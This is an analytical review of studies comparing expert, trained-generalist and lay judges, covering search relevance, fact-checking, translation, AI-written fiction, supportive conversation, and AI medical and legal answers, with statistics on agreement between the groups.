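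Benton compared at least five people with what was often a single person, so his result doesn't show that a junior examiner is as good as a senior one. An average of five senior examiners might have done better. The junior examiners were also trained professionals. Another possible explanation is that they give extra credit to pupils who seem generally able, perhaps because of their fluent writing. That would improve the correlation with other exams without making the marks fairer. Benton considers this idea fanciful, but it is hard to rule out, and fluent writing would matter most in the essay subjects where the average had its largest lead.

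### Judging search results

To compare search engines, researchers need people to judge which documents are relevant to each query. They store these judgements with the queries and documents in a *test collection*, which they can reuse to score other engines. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judge. "Gold" judges had written the queries and were experts in the task behind them. "Silver" judges were experts in the task but had not written the queries, and "bronze" judges had neither written the queries nor had expertise in the task.

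The three groups often disagreed about which documents were relevant, but this matters to someone choosing a search engine only if it changes which engine comes out ahead. Researchers measure how far two rankings agree with *Kendall's tau*, which is the share of pairs of engines that two sets of judgements put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives the figures from Bailey's experiment. On two measures of search quality, tau was 0.96 and 0.94 between gold and silver judges, but only 0.73 and 0.66 between gold and bronze. Replacing the person who wrote the query with another expert reversed 2% or 3% of the pairs, while replacing them with a non-expert reversed 14% to 17%.

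Bailey and his co-authors seem to have been unsure how to interpret this. In one version of their abstract, they conclude that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts. In another, listed under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they conclude that bronze judges "may be able to substitute", with some caution about how the engines compare. The correlations fit the first version better, at least for anyone choosing between engines of similar quality.

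Experts can write down some of the knowledge that generalist judges lack. *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment* (Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment by Kinney and colleagues in which generalists misjudged results because they misunderstood the queries. They became more accurate when experts wrote descriptions of what the user was looking for.

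Clough and colleagues gave their non-experts such descriptions. They compared two search engines for the UK's National Archives, using 48 popular queries. An experienced member of the archives' staff judged the top ten results for each query, and so did workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. About ten workers judged each set of results, and the researchers averaged their scores.

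| | Better engine | Weaker engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top ten results relevant, according to the expert | 81% | 51% |
| Share relevant, according to the crowd | 77% | 63% |
| Expert's satisfaction with the results (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Crowd's satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.08 |

The crowd workers chose the same engine as the expert, and their 45 hours of work cost $43, compared with $106 for the expert's three hours. But they saw less than half the difference in relevance that the expert saw, and they were almost equally satisfied with both engines. If the engines had been closer in quality, the crowd might not have been able to tell them apart.

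The workers also had trouble judging the better engine's results. For queries seeking information rather than a particular page, their scores for the better engine did not correlate with the expert's (−0.03), while the correlation for the weaker engine was 0.52. Clough and colleagues infer that telling good results from very good ones takes expertise. Part of the drop could be a statistical effect, because correlations tend to be lower when all the scores are high and vary little. Comparing the expert's scores with a second expert's would have shown how much of the drop was statistical, but the study had only one expert.

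The more the workers disagreed with one another about a query, the further their average tended to be from the expert's score, with a correlation of 0.54. An organisation could therefore have a crowd judge everything and send only the disputed items to an expert. This wouldn't catch errors when all the workers make the same mistake.

### When the query is a symptom

Palotti and colleagues studied medical searches, where misjudging relevance could do more harm. The queries came from people who had been shown pictures or videos of medical conditions and asked what they would type to find out more. One person, shown the rash of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, typed "39 degree and chicken pox". A page about chickenpox matches that query well but would mislead the patient, so a judge has to assess the page against the correct diagnosis, not just the words of the query.

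Palotti and colleagues used the judgements of medical students, paid €20 an hour, as their reference standard. Two other groups then judged many of the same pages: unpaid medical students, as a class exercise, and volunteers from the researchers' own labs with no medical training. The researchers used each group's judgements to rank 42 sets of search results. The volunteers' rankings correlated with those of the paid students at a tau of 0.67 to 0.75, depending on the measure of quality. That is higher than the 0.32 to 0.60 from assigning relevance at random, but well short of what would make the volunteers interchangeable with the paid students.

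The unpaid medical students did hardly any better than the volunteers, at 0.64 to 0.81, though they presumably knew more medicine. The students had no training in the task and worked under strict time limits, while the volunteers had training and as much time as they wanted. Both groups tended to judge whether a page matched the query instead of whether it fitted the patient's condition. Medical knowledge therefore seems to have been of little use to people who were rushed or hadn't understood the task.

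Swapping one paid student's judgements for another's barely affected the rankings, with a tau of at least 0.90. This overstates how interchangeable the experts were, because only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid judges and the judgements on the rest stayed the same. Palotti and colleagues also asked whether a patient would understand each page, and differences between the groups on that question had no effect on the rankings. It makes sense that people without medical training can judge what others without it will understand.

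As systems improve, even expert judges become unable to compare the best ones reliably. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes an experiment in which two new people judged every topic in a widely used 2019 test collection. They often disagreed with the original judges, but the ranking of search systems stayed stable. The researchers then scored the human judges as if they were search systems, and the best systems were already indistinguishable from them. The researchers put the highest meaningful score at about 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement with the official judgements. A system that scores higher may only have learned the original judges' preferences.

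### Political texts and news

Some judgements mostly require careful reading. Political scientists often need to score party manifestos on matters such as the party's position on the economy, and they have traditionally relied on experts to do it. In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) gave such texts to large numbers of non-experts online, and their combined answers were comparable to the experts'. The researchers had already done the specialist work of deciding which questions to ask about each piece of text. The non-experts only had to understand what the text said, and manifestos are written for voters.

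Benoit and colleagues also argue that crowds make the research easier to check. Another team can give a new crowd the same instructions and see whether the result is the same, but a study that relied on a few experts' interpretations is much harder to repeat. However, repeating a crowd study with the same instructions tests only for noise and won't reveal whether those instructions were misleading.

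In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found that small groups of lay people agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, even though fact-checking seems to demand more of judges because the answer isn't in the text. They used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk saw only the headline and opening lines. Allen and colleagues then averaged the lay ratings within small groups that had equal numbers of people from each political side.

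A group's political balance affects the accuracy of its average rating. If one party's supporters rate a story 10 points too high on a 100-point scale and the other party's rate it 10 points too low, the errors cancel in a balanced group. But if 70% of the group supports the first party, the average will be 4 points too high, however many people take part.

But balancing the parties cannot correct a mistake that both sides make. CSMaP's *A modest ox*, a commentary from researchers at New York University, compares the study with Francis Galton's example of a crowd that accurately guessed the weight of an ox. It points out that an ox has no incentive to hide its weight, whereas someone who publishes false news may be trying to make it look true. Lay people who see only a headline can recognise an implausible story but have no way to detect a plausible lie, so they will look like better judges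 than they are if the articles include few plausible lies.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses balance in a different way in its Community Notes programme. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. Instead of recruiting equal numbers from each side, the system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

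μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The last term is the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. If only one side likes a note, this term accounts for the high ratings, and i_n stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if i_n is high enough, which in practice means that people who usually disagree have found it helpful.

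The programme also selects its contributors. New members can only rate notes until they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the eventual results. This rewards people for predicting a consensus across political divides. That consensus is a reasonable guide to the truth when errors are mostly partisan, but it is much less useful for claims about subjects such as drug interactions, where people on both sides may find the same wrong answer convincing.

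### Medical images and scoring on known items

Organisers can hold a crowd to an expert standard if some items have known answers. Exam boards do this with seed scripts. Clough and colleagues describe a version for online workers in which organisers mix in items that experts have already judged and quickly show workers the right answer when theirs is far off. The organisers can also use these items to tell whose answers to trust.

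*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a crowdsourced game in which players labeled B-lines in lung ultrasounds. B-lines are bright vertical streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs. This kind of task is promising for trained generalists because the sign is visible in the image, players can see hundreds of examples in a short time, and they don't need to know how to treat the patient. Some of the researchers worked at Centaur Labs, which sells medical labels from crowds, so they had a commercial interest in the method.

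Scoring players on known items relies on experts to supply the answers, so players will learn any mistakes the experts share. The method also works best for common findings. If a dangerous abnormality appears in one image out of a thousand, a player who has seen 500 images has probably never seen one with it, and a high score on other images is weak evidence that the player would notice it. The organisers would have to add extra examples.

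### Predicting the results of research

Predicting the result of an experiment combines features of rating and forecasting. The judge reads a description of the study, as a rater would, but the prediction can be checked against the result.

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a PhD in psychology read about 27 well-known findings and predicted whether other researchers had reproduced them. They were right 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. Accuracy rose to 67% when participants also learned how strong the original evidence was.

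A specialist would get the extra information from the statistics in the original paper. Somebody still had to work it out, but the organisers could then pass on this piece of expertise in a sentence. No group of specialists made the same predictions, so the experiment can't show whether 67% is close to what an expert would achieve.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) compared how experts and non-experts predicted the results of an experiment. Participants in the experiment worked on a task under 15 conditions, some of which offered more money and others a different kind of motivation. The study asked 208 academic experts, as well as PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and people recruited online, to predict how much work participants would do in each condition.

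The experts as a group were more accurate than the non-experts, but they had no advantage when DellaVigna and Pope scored only whether people had ranked the conditions correctly. The non-experts apparently knew as well as the experts which incentives would work best but were worse at predicting how large the effects would be. A manager who only wants to choose the best incentive could therefore ask either group, while one deciding whether an incentive is worth its cost would do better to ask the experts. The crowd at the National Archives similarly picked the better search engine but misjudged the size of the difference.

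Among the experts, academic rank, citations, field and experience with the type of experiment were unrelated to accuracy. Effort, confidence and success on other predictions were better predictors. Averaging the forecasts helped even more. The average of the 208 experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

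## Expert and lay ratings of AI writing, translation and supportive conversation

Anyone who can read has some basis for judging a short story, a translated novel or a message of sympathy. When experts and non-experts disagree about such a text, the non-experts may have missed something, or they may want something different. Exam boards avoid this problem because the principal examiner decides what earns a mark. Nobody has that authority over fiction, so researchers who compare judges of AI writing must first decide whose standard to use.

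Most of the non-experts in these studies were lay raters with no training in judging, so trained generalists might agree with experts where these raters did not.

### Imitations of famous authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Nearly all the writers had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts in creative writing. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what the new passage should contain, and they wrote up to 450 words. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

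The 28 writers then judged pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees but no special training in writing judged the same pairs. In one task, readers chose the better-written passage. In the other, they also saw a passage by the real author and chose the closer match in style. The researchers later *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison.

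| | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of choosing AI are p/(1 − p) and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p)/p. The *odds ratio* in this study is the first divided by the second:

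odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that readers preferred the human passage. Squaring makes these preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the writers' 0.13 as roughly an eightfold preference for human work, but the writers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one.

The writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted AI, while general readers leaned towards the AI. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred AI, general readers by a wider margin. The second comparison used only 30 different fine-tuned passages, each paired with three human ones, and covered fewer authors than the first, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change.

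The writers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On the quality of prompted AI, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose AI, these values imply that two writers picked the same passage about 77% of the time and two general readers about 55%. After fine-tuning, the writers' kappa rose to 0.67, even though their choices were now split fairly evenly between AI and human work. So the writers shared a view of which passages were good, including some by AI, and weren't just spotting AI and voting against it.

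A kappa of 0.08 may suggest that general readers were choosing at random, but a large enough group of them can give a fairly stable verdict. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of n judges from the agreement κ between individuals:

reliability = nκ / (1 + (n − 1)κ)

This gives 0.68 for three writers and 0.62 for 19 general readers, the number who judged each of these pairs. A second panel of 19 would therefore reproduce much of the first panel's verdict, but a panel of any size would still favour prompted AI slightly more often than not.

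Effort may also explain part of the gap in agreement. The writers earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. All the writers lived in the United States and most came from its leading writing programmes, so they may agree partly because they learned the same preferences.

### Clichés and the reasons readers gave

The writers and general readers reacted differently to text that looked AI-generated. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher Pangram rated the likelihood that a prompted passage came from AI, the less the writers liked it, but this made little difference to general readers.

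Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link among the writers before fine-tuning, and for almost none of it afterwards. Clichés and the two other style features in the analysis together explained only about a quarter of the link.

Experts may notice clichés because of experience. A writing teacher who has seen a phrase in dozens of student stories will recognize it as overused, though it may seem fresh to a reader who has seen it only twice. Other people could probably learn to notice such phrases by reading a lot of AI text, so this skill may not require a degree.

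Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons readers gave for their choices. They used the same 28 writers and 131 lay judges, and settled each pair by majority vote. The writers preferred human work to prompted AI in 82.7% of pairs. That exceeds the 73% implied by the earlier odds ratio, but a majority vote increases the winning side's share. If three independent judges each choose the human passage 73% of the time, the majority will choose it 82% of the time.

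After fine-tuning, the writers' panels preferred AI writing in 62% of pairs and the lay panels in 69%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups, but with only 90 pairs they could easily have missed one. The 2025 analysis, which used thousands of individual judgements, found a significant difference.

Lay judges mostly praised passages that flowed well, seemed organised or were easy to follow. The writers gave longer explanations and talked more about the narrator's point of view, the imagery and what particular sentences contributed. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was known for very long sentences, so the judge was criticising a successful part of the imitation, though the complaint is fair from someone who wants an easy read.

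The writers' standard was less firm than their agreement suggests. In interviews afterwards, 21 of them saw AI passages they had preferred to another writer's work. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One admitted that she had been looking "primarily for just readability", much as the lay judges had.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite. They combined five datasets, for a total of 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a statistical model that used 17 features of the text, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes in mood, to predict which of two stories that person would prefer. They then grouped readers by the features that mattered most in these models.

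Readers fell into two groups: mostly lay readers, who cared more about readability and rich language, and mostly critics and professional writers, who cared more about themes, rhythm and shifts in emotion. Literature students were spread across both groups, which would make sense if taste changes gradually with training.

However, the lay readers and experts mostly read different stories. Business students compared film synopses by a small AI model with synopses by average writers, and preferred the AI synopses 58% of the time. Critics and professional writers compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI stories 2% of the time. The *New Yorker* stories were presumably much better than the average writers' synopses, so business students might also have preferred them to the AI stories. The 2025 imitation experiment is better evidence that training affects taste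 because both groups read the same pairs.

The experiment's results may not hold for current AI models, because the three it tested are about two years old and newer ones may write better without fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred AI. People chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical readers, but the result is close to the 57% among general readers in the experiment.

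### Translation

A reader who knows English but not Japanese can judge whether a translated novel reads well, but not whether it is faithful to the original. *(Perhaps) Beyond Human Translation* (2024) had at least ten people compare each pair of translated passages without seeing the original, on the assumption that readers should prefer the better translation. This assumption fails when a translator, human or machine, produces a smooth sentence that means something different from the original.

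Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, used more experienced readers, who read between 12 and 120 books a year. Fifteen of them compared published English translations of French, Polish and Japanese novels with AI versions. Each novel had two readers. They first read about 8,000 words of each version, then compared the two in passages of about 300 words, marking good and poor phrases.

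Readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons of long excerpts (63%) and 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages (68%). Only the second result was statistically significant, but the shares are similar, so the difference in significance is probably due mainly to the amount of data rather than the benefit of close reading. The two readers of each book preferred the same version of the long excerpt for only six of the 15 books. On short passages they agreed 64% of the time, and 80% when both had a strong preference.

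These readers had no special training, but they tended to prefer human work, as the trained writers did in the imitation experiment. Perhaps this preference depends on how much people read rather than whether they have studied writing. The two experiments used different texts and AI systems, though, so testing this would require giving avid readers, trained writers and occasional readers the same passages.

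The avid readers couldn't reliably identify the AI version, even after reading both. They guessed correctly in 17 of 30 cases, and in 28 of 30 they thought the version they preferred was the human one. They also couldn't check accuracy without the original text. Some passages won because of a particular word, such as "bento containers" instead of "plastic containers". "Bento" sounds more Japanese, but it may not be the correct translation.

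Accuracy was the main problem in an older study of news translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Professional translators checked translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, and marked every error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). The penalty was 0.1 points for most punctuation slips, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Most of the major errors were mistranslated words and phrases.

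Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals rate the translations on the same seven-point scale, to separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the method. The table shows where two of the human translations ranked.

| | Official contest | Crowd, seven-point scale | Professionals, seven-point scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
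| Chinese to English, second human translation | 9th of 9 | 7th of 10 | 2nd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10th of 10 | 5th of 10 | 3rd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system, but the official contest and the crowd did not. The machine system that came second in the official Chinese-to-English ranking came ninth when professionals judged it. The paraphrase was a deliberately free rewording of a human translation. Freitag and colleagues think it lost marks because crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

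Like the crowd that compared search engines for the UK's National Archives, this crowd also saw much smaller differences than the professionals did. Its average scores for the ten English-to-German translations spanned less than half a point, while the professionals' spanned nearly two. Many automatic scoring programs agreed with the professionals more closely than the contest's human judges did.

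This is strong evidence that professional translators judge differently from crowds, but it doesn't isolate the value of their training, because each segment got three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd. The official rankings are even less comparable. Crowd workers judged the Chinese-to-English translations against a human translation rather than the Chinese original. The English-to-German judges were a mix of researchers and translators, so poor results there can't be attributed to crowd workers.

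The choice of judges mattered because developers were already claiming to have matched human translators. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that a prominent 2018 claim relied on bilingual crowd workers as judges. Earlier studies had supported using such workers, but those studies tested older systems, whose mistakes were presumably easier to see. As AI improves, crowd workers may no longer be good enough judges.

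Researchers have since tried to make the professional method easier to use. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), judges mark where each error is and how serious it is, without naming its type, and then score the whole translation. This method took 32% less time than full error marking, produced higher agreement and removed the need to teach judges a long list of error types. According to *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), the method's inventors also claim that non-experts can use it, but judges still have to notice the errors.

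*Beyond Prompts* (2026) comes closest to testing trained generalists. It had 35 expert translators and 82 "assessors" judge translations from English to Russian. The assessors were native Russian speakers who had passed an English test, but they didn't need a translation degree or professional experience. Both groups received the same training materials and discussed difficult examples together before they started.

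However, the experts had to pass a selection test in correcting translations, and the assessors did not. The median expert also spent 14 minutes on each segment, compared with five for the median assessor. If the experts found more errors, this could be because they looked for longer or had been selected more strictly.

### Supportive conversation

Many people now discuss personal problems with chatbots, so developers need to know how good the replies are. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared judges on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The judges rated 21 aspects of the replies, such as whether the supporter asked questions, gave unwanted advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

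Three communication specialists rated every conversation. Kumar and colleagues measured how well these experts agreed with each other and with crowd workers, using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts' median rating. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 with the experts after seeing three expert-scored examples from each set of conversations.

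The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 aspects. Weighted kappa counts this difference as disagreement, even if both groups rank the replies in the same order. If the difference is consistent, a developer could correct it by lowering all the crowd's scores.

But some of the disagreement was about what the replies meant. In one conversation, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third that it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth that it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way.

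Most of the crowd had little or no training, but one group of eight workers trained for up to an hour, with feedback on 100 ratings, before judging replies on Reddit. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the training did not close the gap with experts, though their figures for these replies are more mixed.

| Aspect of the reply | Agreement between two experts (median kappa) | Agreement between trained workers and experts (kappa) |
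|---|---|---|
| Expresses warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Explores the person's experience | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Communicates understanding | 0.29 | 0.37 |

On two of the three aspects, the trained workers agreed with the experts' median at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. The comparison favours the workers somewhat, because a median of three experts is less noisy than one expert's rating. The sample was only 50 replies, and nobody tested similar untrained workers. Still, the result is more encouraging for trained generalists than the overall figure of 0.33.

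The experts also co-authored the study, and one had trained with another, so they may have shared assumptions that other specialists would question. In one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support rated how the replies made them feel. On six of that set's nine aspects, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' ratings did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11.

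This may mean that the crowd better understood how it feels to receive such a reply. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead that both groups gave high ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree even if neither group had insight into the replies. Comparing how each group ranked the replies, rather than how it scored them, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which standard to use

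If a publisher wants to know which of two stories its customers will enjoy, the customers' preference is the right measure. Experts can only predict it, and the trained writers in the imitation experiment would have predicted it badly. They preferred the human passage to prompted AI nearly three-quarters of the time, while most of the general readers' choices favored the AI passage. For this purpose, representative lay readers are better judges than specialists, and training lay readers might make them less representative.

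Who counts as a customer matters, though. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that people preferred AI-generated poems to poems by famous poets. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) objects that about 90% of those people rarely read poetry, so they may have favored easy reading over depth. Most of the public rarely reads poetry either, so Porter and Machery's study may describe public taste quite well. It is less useful to a poetry publisher, whose customers are the minority who do.

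Even for a mass audience, a quick blind choice may not predict lasting enjoyment well. Someone comparing two short passages can't know whether the same tricks will become tiresome over a whole book or a year of reading AI text. Readers may also like a passage less if they know that AI wrote it. Marco and colleagues cite an estimate that training language models on people's preferences reduced a measure of the models' originality by about 30%. If so, a developer could please raters with each answer and still produce a duller model.

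An editor or writing teacher who wants to assess craft has more reason to ask trained writers, who agree with one another and can point to what works in a passage. Their judgement is still professional taste rather than fact, and it doesn't always favour human work. A translation, however, can misstate the original even if many readers enjoy it, so a publisher could have bilingual checkers look for errors and ask ordinary readers which version they prefer.

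Neither expert nor crowd ratings of emotional support measure whether the person was better off afterwards. A reply that agrees with someone's delusion may make them feel understood and still harm them. Specialists are more likely to know about that danger, but clinical claims require evidence of how the people who received the support fared.

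## Expert and lay ratings of AI answers in medicine, law, science and software

A patient who believes a wrong diagnosis is mistaken in a way that a reader who enjoys a clichéd short story is not. An AI answer about medicine or law can be clear and polite but false, or accurate but missing the most important fact. Lay people often fail to notice such problems, though most participants in these studies had no training and little reason to look anything up.

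### Medical answers that lay readers trusted

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which the language model GPT-3 answered 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with three points for "yes", two for "maybe" and one for "no". The 56% of answers that received at least ten of the twelve possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the rest as low-accuracy.

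Next, 96 lay participants each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers. The answers came from a pool of 30 answers written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

| | Doctors | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
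| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, which would be their miss rate if all of those answers were seriously flawed. On an equal mix of high- and low-accuracy AI answers, participants would agree with the physicians 54% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.08.

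One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. This sounds cautious, and nothing in the wording would alert a lay reader to the error. The doctors' answers were often harder to read, and one about taping fingers to prevent injury had several spelling mistakes. Participants said they understood the AI answers better, which may be partly why they preferred them.

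An answer could be labeled "low-accuracy" even if no physician called it wrong, since three "maybes" and a "yes" gave it only nine points. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later had six other physicians judge the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original physicians, who did know the source, rated the AI's answers significantly lower. The lay participants, who rated low-accuracy AI answers on a par with doctors' answers, may therefore have been less wrong than the study's title suggests. But the physicians' bias against AI can't explain why the participants barely distinguished the better AI answers from the worse ones, since the physicians knew that AI had written both.

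The experiment used GPT-3, a model from 2020, and participants with no training. A trained generalist with ten minutes and a medical reference site could probably have found out that subcutaneous emphysema is not the lung disease that the surgery treats. The experiment didn't measure how often such a person would have caught the errors.

### Newer tests with patients and physicians

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the newer models GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five physicians and ten lay people read each model's answers to 30 questions from a Reddit forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated GPT-5 the most accurate and complete. The lay people rated all three about equally highly. They also tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated those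 answers more accurate and complete.

But physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and how easily they could act on the advice. Lay people weren't asked which answer was most accurate. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so there were few blatant errors for anyone to miss. Claude's answers had a length limit, which may have lowered its completeness scores.

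Lay people do sometimes notice problems. In *But it sounded confident*, participants mostly agreed with a chatbot's accurate medical advice, but they were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios and quite trusting of it in others. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a panel of patients compared chatbot and physician replies to messages from people with cancer. They trusted the two about equally when the messages asked for general education. When the messages called for a medical decision, they gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for physicians. The patients may have spotted medical faults, or they may just have disliked vague replies, since they also rated the chatbot's replies as much less complete.

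People with some medical training find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to find what is wrong with the other. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare GPT-3.5's answers to 70 real questions about drugs with answers from a hospital's drug information centre. All three preferred the centre's answers, but the physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience reported factual errors in 46%, 33% and 56% of the chatbot's answers respectively. If the most experienced physician was right, the other two missed many errors. However, the differences may have more to do with the individuals than with their experience, since there was only one physician at each level and the one with four years reported fewer errors than the one with one year.

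### Omissions and citations

Many flaws in medical answers are omissions. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) scored Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, against criteria written by physicians. Of the accuracy points the summaries lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for stated errors. A general check found nothing false in 93% of the summaries, but where physicians had anticipated a specific and potentially harmful error, the summary made it about one time in five.

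A careful generalist who looked up every statement in these summaries would therefore pass most of them and still miss most of what the physicians objected to. Checking the cited sources wouldn't help much either, because how well a summary matched its sources did not correlate with its accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). A summary can match its sources and still leave out what the patient most needs to know.

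Citations can mislead specialists too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with an AI system's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. A supporting citation made physicians who were wrong more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right (77%, up from 34%), but it also made physicians who were right less likely to resist the AI's advice when it was wrong (35%, down from 92%).

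The advice with citations covered different questions from the advice without them, so the citations may not explain the whole change. Still, these physicians had already reached the right answer, and most of them abandoned it. Generalists would usually start with less confidence in their own view, so they have even more reason to read what a citation says before giving it any weight.

### Legal advice

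Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, showed people in Britain 18 legal problems, each with advice from either a lawyer or ChatGPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. Those who didn't know the source rated the AI's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 people also favoured the AI, by 7.08 to 6.82. Among people who knew the source, the gap almost disappeared.

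A third group could tell the lawyers' advice from the AI's at a rate better than chance. Lay readers can evidently see a difference, but they don't treat the AI's style as a reason for caution.

In one problem, a council had told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. ChatGPT cited two planning laws and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. By following ChatGPT's advice, the homeowner might give up the metal fence unnecessarily. A generalist could find the rule on fences in an official guide, but would first have to suspect that the council might be wrong.

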